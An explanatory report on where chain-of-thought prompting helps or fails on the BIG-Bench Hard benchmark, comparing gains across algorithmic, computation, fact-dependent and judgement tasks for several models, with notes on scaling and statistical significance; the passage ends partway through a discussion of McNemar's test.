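# Where chain-of-thought prompting fails: knowledge-dependent and algorithmic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard

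## What are chain-of-thought prompting and BIG-Bench Hard?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. A team at Google introduced the method under that name in 2022, and it soon became a standard way to get better answers to arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and other questions that take several steps. Accuracy more than doubles on some tasks, but on others, mostly ones that depend on a fact about the world or on what people find funny or consider similar, the written steps add little and sometimes make the model do worse. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks that researchers at Google and Stanford assembled in 2022, includes both kinds of task, so it is useful for studying the difference.

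### Direct answers and written steps

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The text a user supplies at the start is the prompt, and the model's answer is the continuation. If the answer must come immediately after the question, the model has to reach it in the computation for about one token. But if the model can write something else first, it predicts the answer from both the question and that added text.

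*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model wrote 27 when prompted for the answer alone. Prompted for steps as well, it wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and 3 plus 6 is 9, and gave 9 as the answer.

A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. Direct answering, which papers also call standard or answer-only prompting, means prompting for the answer with no steps. The term "chain of thought" slightly overstates what is known. Wei and colleagues chose it because the text mimics step-by-step thinking, but they left open how far the text reflects the computation that produces the answer.

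They used an example to get the model to write out its steps. Before the apple question, their prompt shows a solved problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The direct version gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first calculates that the cans hold 6 balls and then adds 5 and 6. A solved example like this is called an exemplar, and a prompt that contains exemplars is called few-shot. The model learns the pattern from the prompt, without being retrained.

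BBH normally comes with three hand-written exemplars per task, which convey a method as well as a format. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one for Boolean Expressions, a task that asks for the truth value of expressions such as "not ( ( not not True ) )". The direct version gives only the answer, False, after the expression. The chain-of-thought version gives an algorithm that the model can copy. It states the order of operations (brackets, then "not", then "and", then "or"), works out that "not not True" is True, and puts that back into the expression to get "not True", which is False.

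A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction but no exemplars. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran most of BBH this way on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one prompt, they told the model that it was a step-by-step reasoner and should end with a marked final answer. In the other, they told it to give only the answer and show no steps. The models produced about one token per question when answering directly, and an average of 197 and 245 tokens with written steps, across the BBH tasks and two other benchmarks.

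The quantity to watch throughout is the gain:

gain = accuracy with a chain of thought − accuracy with direct answering

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is a model's accuracy with written steps minus its accuracy when it answers directly, in percentage points. If written steps lower accuracy on a task from 60% to 55%, the gain is −5. In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 averaged 55% on BBH when it answered directly and 72% with written steps, an average gain of 17 points.

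The gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on the model and the two prompts being compared, as well as the task. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 three exemplars per task, writing out steps raised its score from 69% to 88%, a gain of 19 points. With only an instruction and no exemplars, the score rose from 70% to 78%, a gain of 8 points. Direct answering scored about the same in both set-ups, so any benefit from the exemplars came when GPT-4 wrote out its steps.

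Newer systems called reasoning models complicate the comparison. Developers train these models to produce long chains of thought before answering, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. Because a reasoning model writes steps without being prompted to, a researcher who wants to measure its gain from chain of thought has to find a way to stop it from writing them.

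### Choosing 23 tasks out of 204

BBH is a selection from the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-Bench, a collection of tests that its organisers believed were beyond the language models of the time. Pawitan and Holmes (2025) report in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* that BIG-Bench has 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions. Its subjects include linguistics, physics, social bias and film recommendation. The best models of 2022 averaged under 20 on a scale where 100 means very good performance.

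Human raters took the same tests and could search the internet as they worked, according to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI. No model beat the best rater on any task, although on some tasks the best model beat the average rater. On a question about which sport an athlete plays, a rater can look the athlete up, while the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

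Schaeffer and colleagues list the filters that were then used to select tasks for BBH. The filters removed tasks with more than three subtasks, tasks with fewer than 103 examples (presumably three for the prompt and a hundred to test on), and tasks without scores from human raters. They also removed tasks that weren't scored by multiple choice or by exact match, which requires the model's answer to equal the stored answer character for character. The last filter removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average rater. "Hard" therefore means hard for the models of 2022 when they answered directly.

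The creators of BBH may also have removed some tasks by hand after filtering. According to *Big-Bench Hard*, an unsigned wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, the filters left 36 tasks, and the creators then removed 13 because they needed highly specialised knowledge, had ambiguous wording, or seemed unsuitable for chain-of-thought prompting. The account by Schaeffer and colleagues does not include this step, and an unsigned wiki is weak evidence. If the wiki is right, though, BBH is slightly biased in favour of chain-of-thought prompting, because its creators had already removed tasks where they expected it not to help.

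Most tasks have 250 questions. The exceptions are Penguins in a Table with 146, Snarks with 178 and Causal Judgement with 187. Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects each come in versions with three, five and seven objects, so the 23 tasks are stored in 27 files, and some papers report 27 results. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) gives the total as 6,511 questions, which matches 24 files of 250 plus the three smaller ones. On a task of 250 questions, each question accounts for 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

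Thirteen of the tasks are multiple choice with lettered options. Six require one of two answers (true or false, yes or no, or valid or invalid). The other four require a number, a list of words or a string of brackets. The answer format determines the chance rate (the accuracy of blind guessing), which varies a lot across tasks.

### The eleven algorithmic tasks

Researchers divide BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) into 11 algorithmic tasks and 12 natural language processing (NLP) tasks. NLP is the field that studies how computers handle human language. An algorithmic task is one that a fixed procedure can solve from the text of the question. The chance rates and rater scores here are percentages from Li and colleagues.

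| Algorithmic task | What it asks | Chance | Average rater | Best rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean Expressions | Truth value of an expression in "and", "or" and "not" | 50 | 79 | 100 |
| Dyck Languages | Closing brackets that complete a sequence | 1 | 48 | 100 |
| Geometric Shapes | Name of the shape that a list of drawing commands produces | 12 | 54 | 100 |
| Logical Deduction | Order of several objects, from clues | 23 | 40 | 89 |
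| Multistep Arithmetic | Value of a long bracketed sum | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Navigate | Whether a list of moves leads back to the start | 50 | 82 | 100 |
| Object Counting | Number of things of one kind in a list | 0 | 86 | 100 |
| Temporal Sequences | When a person was free, from an account of the day | 25 | 91 | 100 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | Who holds what after a series of swaps | 23 | 65 | 100 |
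| Web of Lies | Whether the last person in a chain of claims tells the truth | 50 | 81 | 100 |
| Word Sorting | A list of words in alphabetical order | 0 | 63 | 100 |

The 23% for Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects is an average over the versions with three, five and seven options.

*Meta-Reasoning* (2023) works through a small example from Tracking Shuffled Objects. Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. The question is which ball Bob ends up with. After the first swap, Alice holds pink and Claire yellow. After the second, Alice holds blue and Bob pink. After the third, Bob holds yellow and Claire pink, so the answer is yellow. Each step depends only on the one before it, and the task requires no outside knowledge. Longer versions work the same way. *The Wisdom of Hindsight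 Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) includes one with seven people and a lettered list of colours to choose from.

The average human rater scored 10% on Multistep Arithmetic and the best scored 25%. These scores reflect patience with long sums more than human ability, so beating the average rater on this task is very different from beating the average rater on Temporal Sequences, who scored 91%.

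### The twelve language tasks

The other 12 tasks, called language tasks from here on, have less in common. It helps to split them into three kinds.

Some of the NLP tasks require computation on text given in the question. In Penguins in a Table, for instance, the question includes a small table of penguins, and the task may be to find the oldest one. A procedure can find the answer from the table alone, as with the shuffled balls, so the label "NLP" is almost no help in understanding what the task requires.

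Other tasks are fact-dependent, meaning that they require a fact the question leaves out. In Sports Understanding, the model must judge whether a sentence is plausible. Wei and colleagues give the example "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship." In their chain of thought, Moutinho is a soccer player and the NFC championship is part of American football, so the sentence is not plausible. The reasoning is trivial once both facts are known, but neither can be worked out from the question.

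In the judgement tasks, the correct answer is what people find funny, similar, sarcastic or causal. In Ruin Names, the model must pick the humorous one from several small alterations of an artist's or film's name. In Movie Recommendation, it must pick a film similar to four others. In one example from Li and colleagues, the four are Batman, The Mask, The Fugitive and Pretty Woman, and the options are The Front Page, Maelstrom, The Lion King and Lamerica. The answer is The Lion King, which, like the four, is a popular Hollywood film, and all five came out within a few years of one another. The choice feels right to most people who know the films, but it's hard to name a rule that selects it, and someone who went by genre could easily choose a different film.

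In Causal Judgement, the model reads a short story and predicts how a typical person would answer a question about what caused what. Pawitan and Holmes quote a story about a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to be elsewhere. One day both touch it, the machine short-circuits, and the question is whether the black wire caused it. The two wires contribute equally to the physical effect, but the answer depends on whether ordinary people would blame a wire that was where it should have been.

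| Language task | What it asks | Kind | Chance | Average rater | Best rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a Table | A question about a small table | Computation over text | – | 78 | 100 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | Colour, number or position of things on a surface | Computation over text | 12 | 75 | 100 |
| Date Understanding | A date, worked out from a few sentences | Computation over text | 17 | 77 | 100 |
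| Formal Fallacies | Whether an argument is deductively valid | Computation over text | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| Sports Understanding | Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | Fact-dependent | 50 | 71 | 100 |
| Salient Translation Error Detection | Type of error in a translation from German | Fact-dependent | 17 | 37 | 80 |
| Hyperbaton | Which phrase has its adjectives in the right order | Fact-dependent | 50 | 75 | 100 |
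| Disambiguation QA | What a pronoun refers to, if that is clear | Fact-dependent | 33 | 67 | 93 |
| Causal Judgement | Whether people would say that one event caused another | Judgement | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Movie Recommendation | Which film is most like four others | Judgement | 25 | 61 | 90 |
| Ruin Names | Which alteration of a name is funny | Judgement | 25 | 78 | 100 |
| Snarks | Which of two similar sentences is sarcastic | Judgement | 50 | 77 | 100 |

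Two of the chance rates that Li and colleagues report look like mistakes. They give 25% for Formal Fallacies, where a guess between valid and invalid is right half the time, so the table has 50. They give 0% for Penguins in a Table even though it is multiple choice, so the table has a dash. With the Formal Fallacies correction, guessing would average at least 32% on the language tasks and 21% on the algorithmic ones, which include all four tasks without fixed options. The language tasks therefore have somewhat less room for a large gain, regardless of how much the written steps help.

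The division into three kinds is this report's own and not part of the benchmark. Mehrafarin and Konstas use six types of reasoning, and the BBH paper discusses its results under four headings, including world knowledge and multilingual knowledge. The division used here is useful because it separates tasks where a fact is missing from tasks that depend on taste. A chain of thought could, at least in principle, include the missing fact, but it is less clear what it could include that would settle whether a joke is funny.

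Outside research gives some support for the "computation over text" group. Mehrafarin and Konstas class Penguins in a Table with the logic puzzles, and they put Date Understanding and Colored Objects next to Tracking Shuffled Objects. Li and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which a model wrote a Python program for each question and the program then ran without further help from the model. Among the language tasks, Penguins in a Table scored 88% this way, Colored Objects 64% and Date Understanding 59%. The other nine scored 0%. Logical Deduction and Navigate, which are both algorithmic, also scored 0%, so a zero doesn't prove that no program could do the task. For those tasks, the programs called functions that only a language model could fill in. But the scores on the three language tasks whose programs did run are evidence that much of the work in answering their questions is calculation.

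Several tasks fit more than one category. Date Understanding is mostly counting, but the count often depends on the length of a month, which the question doesn't give. Movie Recommendation requires both judgement and some knowledge of the films. Hyperbaton and the translation task depend on knowledge of English and German rather than facts about the world, and someone who knows the rule for English adjectives (size before shape, shape before colour, and so on) can solve Hyperbaton by sorting. Disambiguation QA could be classed as judgement. In "The homeowner asked the inspector if the house they had purchased was structurally sound", a reader takes "they" to mean the homeowner by knowing who buys houses and who inspects them, and how much ambiguity to tolerate is partly a matter of opinion.

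Algorithmic tasks can also require knowledge from outside the question. An Object Counting question may list an orange, a violin, two peaches and a pepper among other things and ask for the number of fruits. The counting is mechanical, but it depends on knowing that a peach is a fruit and a violin isn't, which is knowledge that any large model has.

### The 2022 results

The first experiments on BBH compared direct answering with written steps on three families of models: PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI's InstructGPT and Codex, the latter trained heavily on program code. The news site Synced reported at the time, in *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance*, that written steps improved all three by double digits. With written steps, PaLM passed the average human rater on 10 of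 the 23 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17.

These were striking scores for tasks picked because models had failed to reach the average rater, and they did a lot to establish the view that direct answering had underestimated what models could do. GPT-4 has since scored 88% with exemplars, compared with the average rater's 68%, and later models came close to full marks on many BBH tasks. This led researchers to build a harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, in 2025.

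A count of tasks passed also doesn't show where the improvement came from. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the 2022 data task by task and found that Codex's high average came from large improvements on the algorithmic tasks. Its improvements on the language tasks were mediocre, and writing out steps made it worse on some of them.

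## Which BIG-Bench Hard tasks gain from written steps, and which do not?

The labels "algorithmic" and "language" only roughly predict which tasks gain from written steps. Several language tasks gain about as much as a typical algorithmic task, mostly ones that require calculation from the text of the question. A few algorithmic tasks gain almost nothing.

### Two small open models

In the newest task-by-task comparison, from November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks without exemplars. Of these, 23 came from BBH, counting each size of Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects as a separate task. The other two were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

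The researchers left out four BBH tasks. They excluded Salient Translation Error Detection because the models often failed to write any steps. They excluded Word Sorting, Dyck Languages and Formal Fallacies because they couldn't extract answers reliably enough in a later part of their experiment.

| Task | Type | Llama, direct | Llama, steps | Gain | Qwen, direct | Qwen, steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
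| GSM8K (not in BBH) | Arithmetic | 9 | 85 | +76 | 20 | 90 | +70 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0 | 66 | +65 | 2 | 89 | +87 |
| Object Counting | Arithmetic | 41 | 80 | +38 | 49 | 79 | +30 |
| Boolean Expressions | Logical | 58 | 84 | +26 | 72 | 95 | +23 |
| Logical Deduction (3) | Logical | 51 | 74 | +23 | 76 | 88 | +12 |
| Logical Deduction (5) | Logical | 37 | 51 | +14 | 54 | 65 | +12 |
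| Logical Deduction (7) | Logical | 30 | 42 | +12 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Web of Lies | Logical | 51 | 92 | +40 | 58 | 95 | +37 |
| Penguins in a Table | Logical | 42 | 86 | +44 | 52 | 97 | +45 |
| Temporal Sequences | Temporal | 78 | 89 | +11 | 73 | 79 | +6 |
| Date Understanding | Temporal | 47 | 72 | +24 | 57 | 75 | +18 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | Temporal | 33 | 63 | +30 | 27 | 82 | +54 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | Temporal | 16 | 58 | +42 | 19 | 84 | +64 |
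| Tracking Shuffled Objects (7) | Temporal | 16 | 45 | +29 | 13 | 74 | +61 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | Temporal | 56 | 78 | +22 | 62 | 87 | +26 |
| Navigate | Spatial | 60 | 79 | +20 | 68 | 87 | +19 |
| Geometric Shapes | Spatial | 18 | 41 | +22 | 44 | 61 | +18 |
| Causal Judgement | Causal | 53 | 59 | +6 | 56 | 55 | −1 |
| StrategyQA (not in BBH) | Causal | 64 | 75 | +11 | 69 | 74 | +5 |
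| Sports Understanding | Causal | 74 | 79 | +5 | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Movie Recommendation | Causal | 63 | 53 | −10 | 66 | 60 | −6 |
| Hyperbaton | Linguistic | 74 | 78 | +4 | 60 | 83 | +22 |
| Disambiguation QA | Linguistic | 35 | 57 | +22 | 58 | 66 | +9 |
| Snarks | Linguistic | 62 | 71 | +9 | 74 | 76 | +3 |
| Ruin Names | Linguistic | 71 | 62 | −9 | 54 | 51 | −3 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded accuracies, so some differ by a point from the values you would get using the table's other columns. "Temporal" is short for temporal reasoning and state tracking, and "Causal" for causal, commonsense and knowledge tasks.

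Written steps raised average accuracy by 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen, but few tasks had gains close to these averages. On Multistep Arithmetic, Llama got one of the 250 problems right when it answered directly. With written steps, it got about two thirds right, and Qwen did even better.

On Web of Lies, writing out steps raised Llama's accuracy from 51%, about what guessing would give, to 92%. In one question, Tamika is a liar, Raymond calls Tamika truthful, and Willian calls Raymond truthful. Shaunda then calls Willian a liar, and Elanor backs Shaunda. Llama had to decide whether Elanor tells the truth. When it answered directly, it incorrectly said no. When it wrote out steps, it started from Tamika, worked out that Raymond must be lying, and eventually reached the correct answer, yes.

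Llama answered one Movie Recommendation question correctly without written steps but incorrectly with them. The question was which film is similar to *Rocky*, *Star Wars*, *Toy Story* and *The Terminator*. Llama's direct answer was *Independence Day*. When it wrote out steps, it looked for a theme or genre that the four films share and chose *The Extraordinary Adventures of Adèle Blanc-Sec*, a French fantasy film. Movie Recommendation and Ruin Names are the only tasks on which both models were less accurate with written steps.

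Some tasks gained little from written steps even though they had room to improve. On Causal Judgement, where guessing is right half the time, Llama's direct answers scored 53% and Qwen's 56%. Direct answers on Web of Lies scored about the same, but on Causal Judgement written steps raised Llama's score by only 6 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.

Longer chains of thought don't reliably bring larger gains. Llama gained 40 points on Web of Lies with 120 tokens per question, but lost 10 points on Movie Recommendation with 258. Qwen averaged 381 tokens per question on Movie Recommendation, its third-highest average. Its second-highest was 426 tokens, on the seven-object version of Logical Deduction, where it gained 2 points.

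Averaging the gains within each type of reasoning gives a clear order:

| Type of reasoning | Tasks | Llama, mean gain | Qwen, mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | +59.7 | +62.3 |
| Logical | 6 | +26.5 | +21.8 |
| Temporal and state tracking | 6 | +26.3 | +38.2 |
| Spatial and geometric | 2 | +21.0 | +18.5 |
| Linguistic and pragmatic | 4 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
| Causal, commonsense and knowledge | 4 | +3.0 | +0.8 |

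The top and bottom categories in this table each include one task from outside BIG-Bench Hard. Without GSM8K, the arithmetic gains fall to 51.5 and 58.5 points, still well above the other categories. Without StrategyQA, the average gain on causal, commonsense and knowledge tasks is within a point of zero for both models.

Written steps help both models on nearly the same tasks. Causal Judgement is the only task where they raise one model's score and lower the other's. The size of the gain differs more between the models. On Hyperbaton, Qwen gained 22 points and Llama gained 4. On Disambiguation QA, Qwen gained 9 and Llama gained 22.

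### An older model on all 23 tasks

Li and colleagues published results for an older and differently prompted model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with three exemplars per task. Their table has the advantage of covering the whole benchmark. Here it is in order of gain:

| Task | Kind | Direct | Written steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Algorithmic | 30 | 82 | +52 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Algorithmic | 0 | 48 | +48 |
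| Tracking Shuffled Objects | Algorithmic | 25 | 72 | +47 |
| Web of Lies | Algorithmic | 54 | 100 | +46 |
| Dyck Languages | Algorithmic | 6 | 50 | +44 |
| Navigate | Algorithmic | 58 | 94 | +36 |
| Sports Understanding | Language: fact-dependent | 72 | 96 | +24 |
| Date Understanding | Language: computation over text | 61 | 84 | +23 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | Language: computation over text | 64 | 87 | +23 |
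| Temporal Sequences | Algorithmic | 38 | 60 | +22 |
| Penguins in a Table | Language: computation over text | 62 | 82 | +20 |
| Geometric Shapes | Algorithmic | 48 | 66 | +18 |
| Logical Deduction | Algorithmic | 49 | 66 | +17 |
| Boolean Expressions | Algorithmic | 88 | 89 | +1 |
| Hyperbaton | Language: fact-dependent | 63 | 64 | +1 |
| Snarks | Language: judgement | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| Causal Judgement | Language: judgement | 64 | 64 | 0 |
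| Formal Fallacies | Language: computation over text | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Word Sorting | Algorithmic | 51 | 50 | −1 |
| Disambiguation QA | Language: fact-dependent | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Movie Recommendation | Language: judgement | 85 | 81 | −4 |
| Salient Translation Error Detection | Language: fact-dependent | 66 | 61 | −5 |
| Ruin Names | Language: judgement | 76 | 70 | −6 |

Thirteen tasks gained at least 17 points, and the other ten gained at most 1. Nine of the thirteen are algorithmic, three are language tasks that mostly require computation over the text, and one is Sports Understanding.

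On average, written steps raised accuracy from 41% to 71% on the algorithmic tasks and from 67% to 74% on the language tasks. However, none of the 12 language tasks had a modest gain. Date Understanding, Penguins in a Table, Colored Objects and Sports Understanding gained 90 points in total, while the other eight lost 15, an average of about 2 each. The net gain was 75 points, or about 6 per task.

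The four tasks that gained from written steps had only slightly more room to improve than the other eight. Their average rose from 65% with direct answers to 87% with written steps, while the average for the other eight fell from 69% to 67%.

Nineteen BBH tasks appear in both studies. Sorting them by what they require, and averaging over the sizes of Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects, gives these mean gains:

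| Kind of task | Tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 9 | +30 | +32 | +32 |
| Language: computation over text | 3 | +30 | +30 | +22 |
| Language: fact-dependent | 3 | +10 | +12 | +8 |
| Language: judgement | 4 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

For Llama and Qwen, written steps helped the computation tasks in the language group as much as they helped the algorithmic tasks. Judgement tasks gained nothing on average in any of the three models. The models come from different developers, and only one was given exemplars, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern comes from the tasks rather than from a particular model or prompt.

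The fact-dependent row is much less reliable. Each model's average depends on one large gain, on Disambiguation QA for Llama, Hyperbaton for Qwen and Sports Understanding for text-davinci-003. Without that task, the averages drop to about 5, 7 and −1. The row therefore doesn't show that written steps give a steady 10 points on questions that need outside knowledge.

A much larger set of models has the same overall gap between algorithmic and language tasks. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 28 open models of up to 35 billion parameters on nine of the algorithmic tasks and all 12 language tasks. The algorithmic tasks gained 14.5 points more from chain-of-thought than the language tasks did. Models sometimes write out their working even when the prompt forbids it, so the team also forced direct answers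 by starting each reply for the model and cutting it off after 16 tokens. The gap then grew to 18.2 points.

### Tasks that break the pattern

The most surprising large gain is on Sports Understanding, which takes almost no reasoning once the facts are known. Text-davinci-003 improved from 72% to 96%, while Llama and Qwen improved by only 5 points from a similar starting accuracy. The size of the gain therefore depends on the model, which seems less true of Web of Lies, where all three models gained between 37 and 46 points.

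Boolean Expressions is a purely mechanical task, but text-davinci-003 gained only 1 point from written steps because its direct answers were already 88% correct. Llama and Qwen started at 58% and 72%, so they had more room to improve, and gained 26 and 23 points. A small gain can mean either that the model didn't need the steps or that the steps failed, and only the accuracy of its direct answers can distinguish the two.

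Word Sorting can't be explained that way. Text-davinci-003 sorted about half the lists correctly with or without written steps, so it had plenty of room to improve. Alphabetizing is also one of the clearest examples of a fixed procedure in the benchmark. The published numbers for this task may be less reliable than the others. When Schaeffer and colleagues reran Codex on BBH, their accuracies closely matched the published ones for both kinds of prompt on every task except Word Sorting.

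Formal Fallacies is the equivalent exception among the language tasks. On this task, text-davinci-003 scored 56% both with and without written steps, slightly better than guessing. The steps ought to have helped, because the question contains the whole argument and whether the conclusion follows is a matter of logic. Other researchers found the same exceptions. *Reprompting* (2023), a paper about generating chain-of-thought prompts automatically, lists Formal Fallacies, Word Sorting and Movie Recommendation (the only one of the three that involves taste) as tasks where a chain of thought brings little or inconsistent improvement.

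These two exceptions are among the four tasks that Mehrafarin and Konstas left out. Text-davinci-003 gained nothing on three of those tasks and 44 points on the fourth, Dyck Languages. Leaving them out probably makes the division between calculation and everything else look slightly clearer in the 2026 results than it would on the full benchmark.

### How the gain changes with model size

A model benefits from writing out steps only if it is capable enough to carry them out. The best task-by-task evidence comes from Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They were studying a new training method, but for comparison they also ran BBH on unmodified versions of Flan-PaLM, which is Google's PaLM after further training on about 1,800 tasks. They used three exemplars per task and tested models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, plus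 a second 62-billion-parameter model whose PaLM base had trained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 780 billion.

This table has the gain in points for 13 of the tasks, with the average over all 27 BBH files in the last row:

| Task | 8B | 62B | 62B, more text | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | −2 | +41 | +46 | +40 |
| Object Counting | −3 | −2 | +14 | +33 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0 | −1 | +16 | +32 |
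| Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | −1 | +10 | +14 | +32 |
| Navigate | −13 | −17 | +7 | +11 |
| Word Sorting | −3 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | +2 | −4 | +10 | +14 |
| Penguins in a Table | +1 | +13 | +14 | +12 |
| Sports Understanding | +6 | +3 | +2 | +6 |
| Salient Translation Error Detection | −27 | −6 | −7 | −6 |
| Movie Recommendation | −28 | −9 | +1 | +2 |
| Snarks | −8 | +1 | −3 | −7 |
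| Ruin Names | −14 | −16 | +10 | −18 |
| **All of BBH** | **−6** | **−2** | **+4** | **+8** |

Written steps lowered the smallest model's average accuracy from 36% to 31% and raised the largest model's from 58% to 66%. Of the two models with 62 billion parameters, one lost 2 points on average and the other gained 4. The benefit therefore depends on how capable a model is after training, and parameter count is only a rough guide to that.

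Increasing model size brought large gains from written steps mainly on tasks that require calculation. On Object Counting, Multistep Arithmetic and Tracking Shuffled Objects, the gain rose from roughly zero at 8 billion parameters to more than 30 points at 540 billion. On Web of Lies, almost all of the increase came between 8 and 62 billion. On Movie Recommendation, written steps stopped lowering accuracy in the larger models but barely raised it. On Ruin Names, the effect fluctuated with size, and the largest model lost the most, falling from 81% to 63% when it wrote out steps.

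In the table, Word Sorting gained at most 2 points at any Flan-PaLM size, which suggests that text-davinci-003's near-zero result was not a fluke. Sports Understanding gained between 2 and 6 points at every size, far less than text-davinci-003's 24. Flan-PaLM also had three exemplars, so exemplars alone don't produce the large gain. The bigger Flan-PaLM models had less room to improve because they started at about 80%, but the smallest started at 64% and still gained only 6 points.

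Some of the losses among the smaller models probably have little to do with reasoning. On Salient Translation Error Detection, the 8-billion model scored 0% with written steps, although guessing would get about 17%. On Disambiguation QA, the first 62-billion model fell from 69% to 26% with written steps, while guessing would get 33%. Bad reasoning alone would be unlikely to score so far below chance. More likely, the models often finished without giving an answer that the scoring program could read.

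Early results like these led to the view that written steps only help very large models. Li and colleagues found the same thing when they compared four OpenAI models: only the largest, text-davinci-003, benefited from a chain of thought. But that threshold has moved a long way. Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as the smallest Flan-PaLM, and written steps raised its average by 23 points instead of lowering it by 6. (The Llama average includes GSM8K and omits four BBH tasks, but those differences are too small to account for the change.)

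Ariel and colleagues studied eight series of newer models, each from one developer and in several sizes. On BBH, the gain from written steps over a direct answer grew with model size in six of the eight series when they asked for the direct answer, and in all eight when they forced it. Writing out steps rarely lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in a series.

Above a certain level of capability, the average gain can shrink again, because direct answers improve and accuracy with written steps approaches its ceiling. Among the Mistral 3 models that Ariel and colleagues tested, written steps raised the accuracy of the smallest (8.9 billion parameters) from 52% to 82%, a gain of 30 points, and that of the largest (675 billion) from 65% to 88%, a gain of 23.5 points. Three other large models, from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, gained between 20 and 28 points, so written steps still help models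 of this generation substantially on BBH as a whole.

Among large models, Ariel and colleagues report the smallest gain for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On a sample of 100 questions, it scored 84% when asked for the answer alone and 92% with written steps. When the researchers forced it to answer directly, its accuracy fell to 76%, which raised the gain from 8 points to 16.

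## How much of the difference comes from the prompts, the labels and small samples?

Prompts, scoring and luck explain much of the results on individual tasks, including most of the small losses, but not why tasks that require calculation gain so much more than tasks that depend on taste. That gap appears with and without exemplars and under different instructions, and it is much too large to be due to chance.

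### Small samples

A model's accuracy on 250 questions is only an estimate of how often it would answer questions of that kind correctly. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate because of which questions happened to be in the test. For an accuracy p on n questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Researchers usually want the difference to be about twice this standard error before they rule out luck.

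When text-davinci-003 wrote out steps on Movie Recommendation, its accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. The standard error of that difference is 3.4 points, so the fall is only 1.2 standard errors. The rise from 72% to 96% on Sports Understanding is 7.7 standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The largest loss for text-davinci-003, 6 points on Ruin Names, is 1.5 standard errors, so the results from Li and colleagues don't establish that written steps hurt the model on any single task. Llama's losses on Movie Recommendation and Ruin Names are slightly more than two standard errors each, but Mehrafarin and Konstas tested 25 tasks, and about one comparison in twenty differs by more than two standard errors by chance. Some losses are clearly real, such as the largest Flan-PaLM's drop from 81% to 63% on Ruin Names, which is 4.6 standard errors.

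Many experiments use even fewer questions. Qwen4-Max's 8-point gain on a sample of 100 questions is 1.8 standard errors, while its 16-point gain over a forced direct answer is 3.2. *Evaluating the Effects of Prompt Perturbation on Bias and Hallucination* (2026) used 40 questions from each of three BBH tasks, including Sports Understanding. With 40 questions and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of a difference is about 9 points, so one prompt could look 15 points better than another by chance.

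These calculations all treat the two runs as independent, but they aren't, because the model answers the same questions both times. Questions it gets right under both prompts, or wrong under both, don't show whether the steps help or hurt, so a better test leaves them out.

McNemar's test does this by counting only the questions where the result changed. Let b be the number that written steps fixed (wrong when answered directly, right with steps) and c the number they broke. If the steps had no overall effect, each changed question would be equally likely to have been fixed or broken. The test statistic is (b − c) / √(b + c), and its size can be read as a number of standard errors.

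Here are two invented cases. In both, a model loses 10 of 250 questions, or 4 points:

| | Fixed | Broken | Changed | Test statistic | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 15 | 25 | 40 | −1.6 | 15% |
| Second case | 2 | 12 | 14 | −2.7 | 1.3% |

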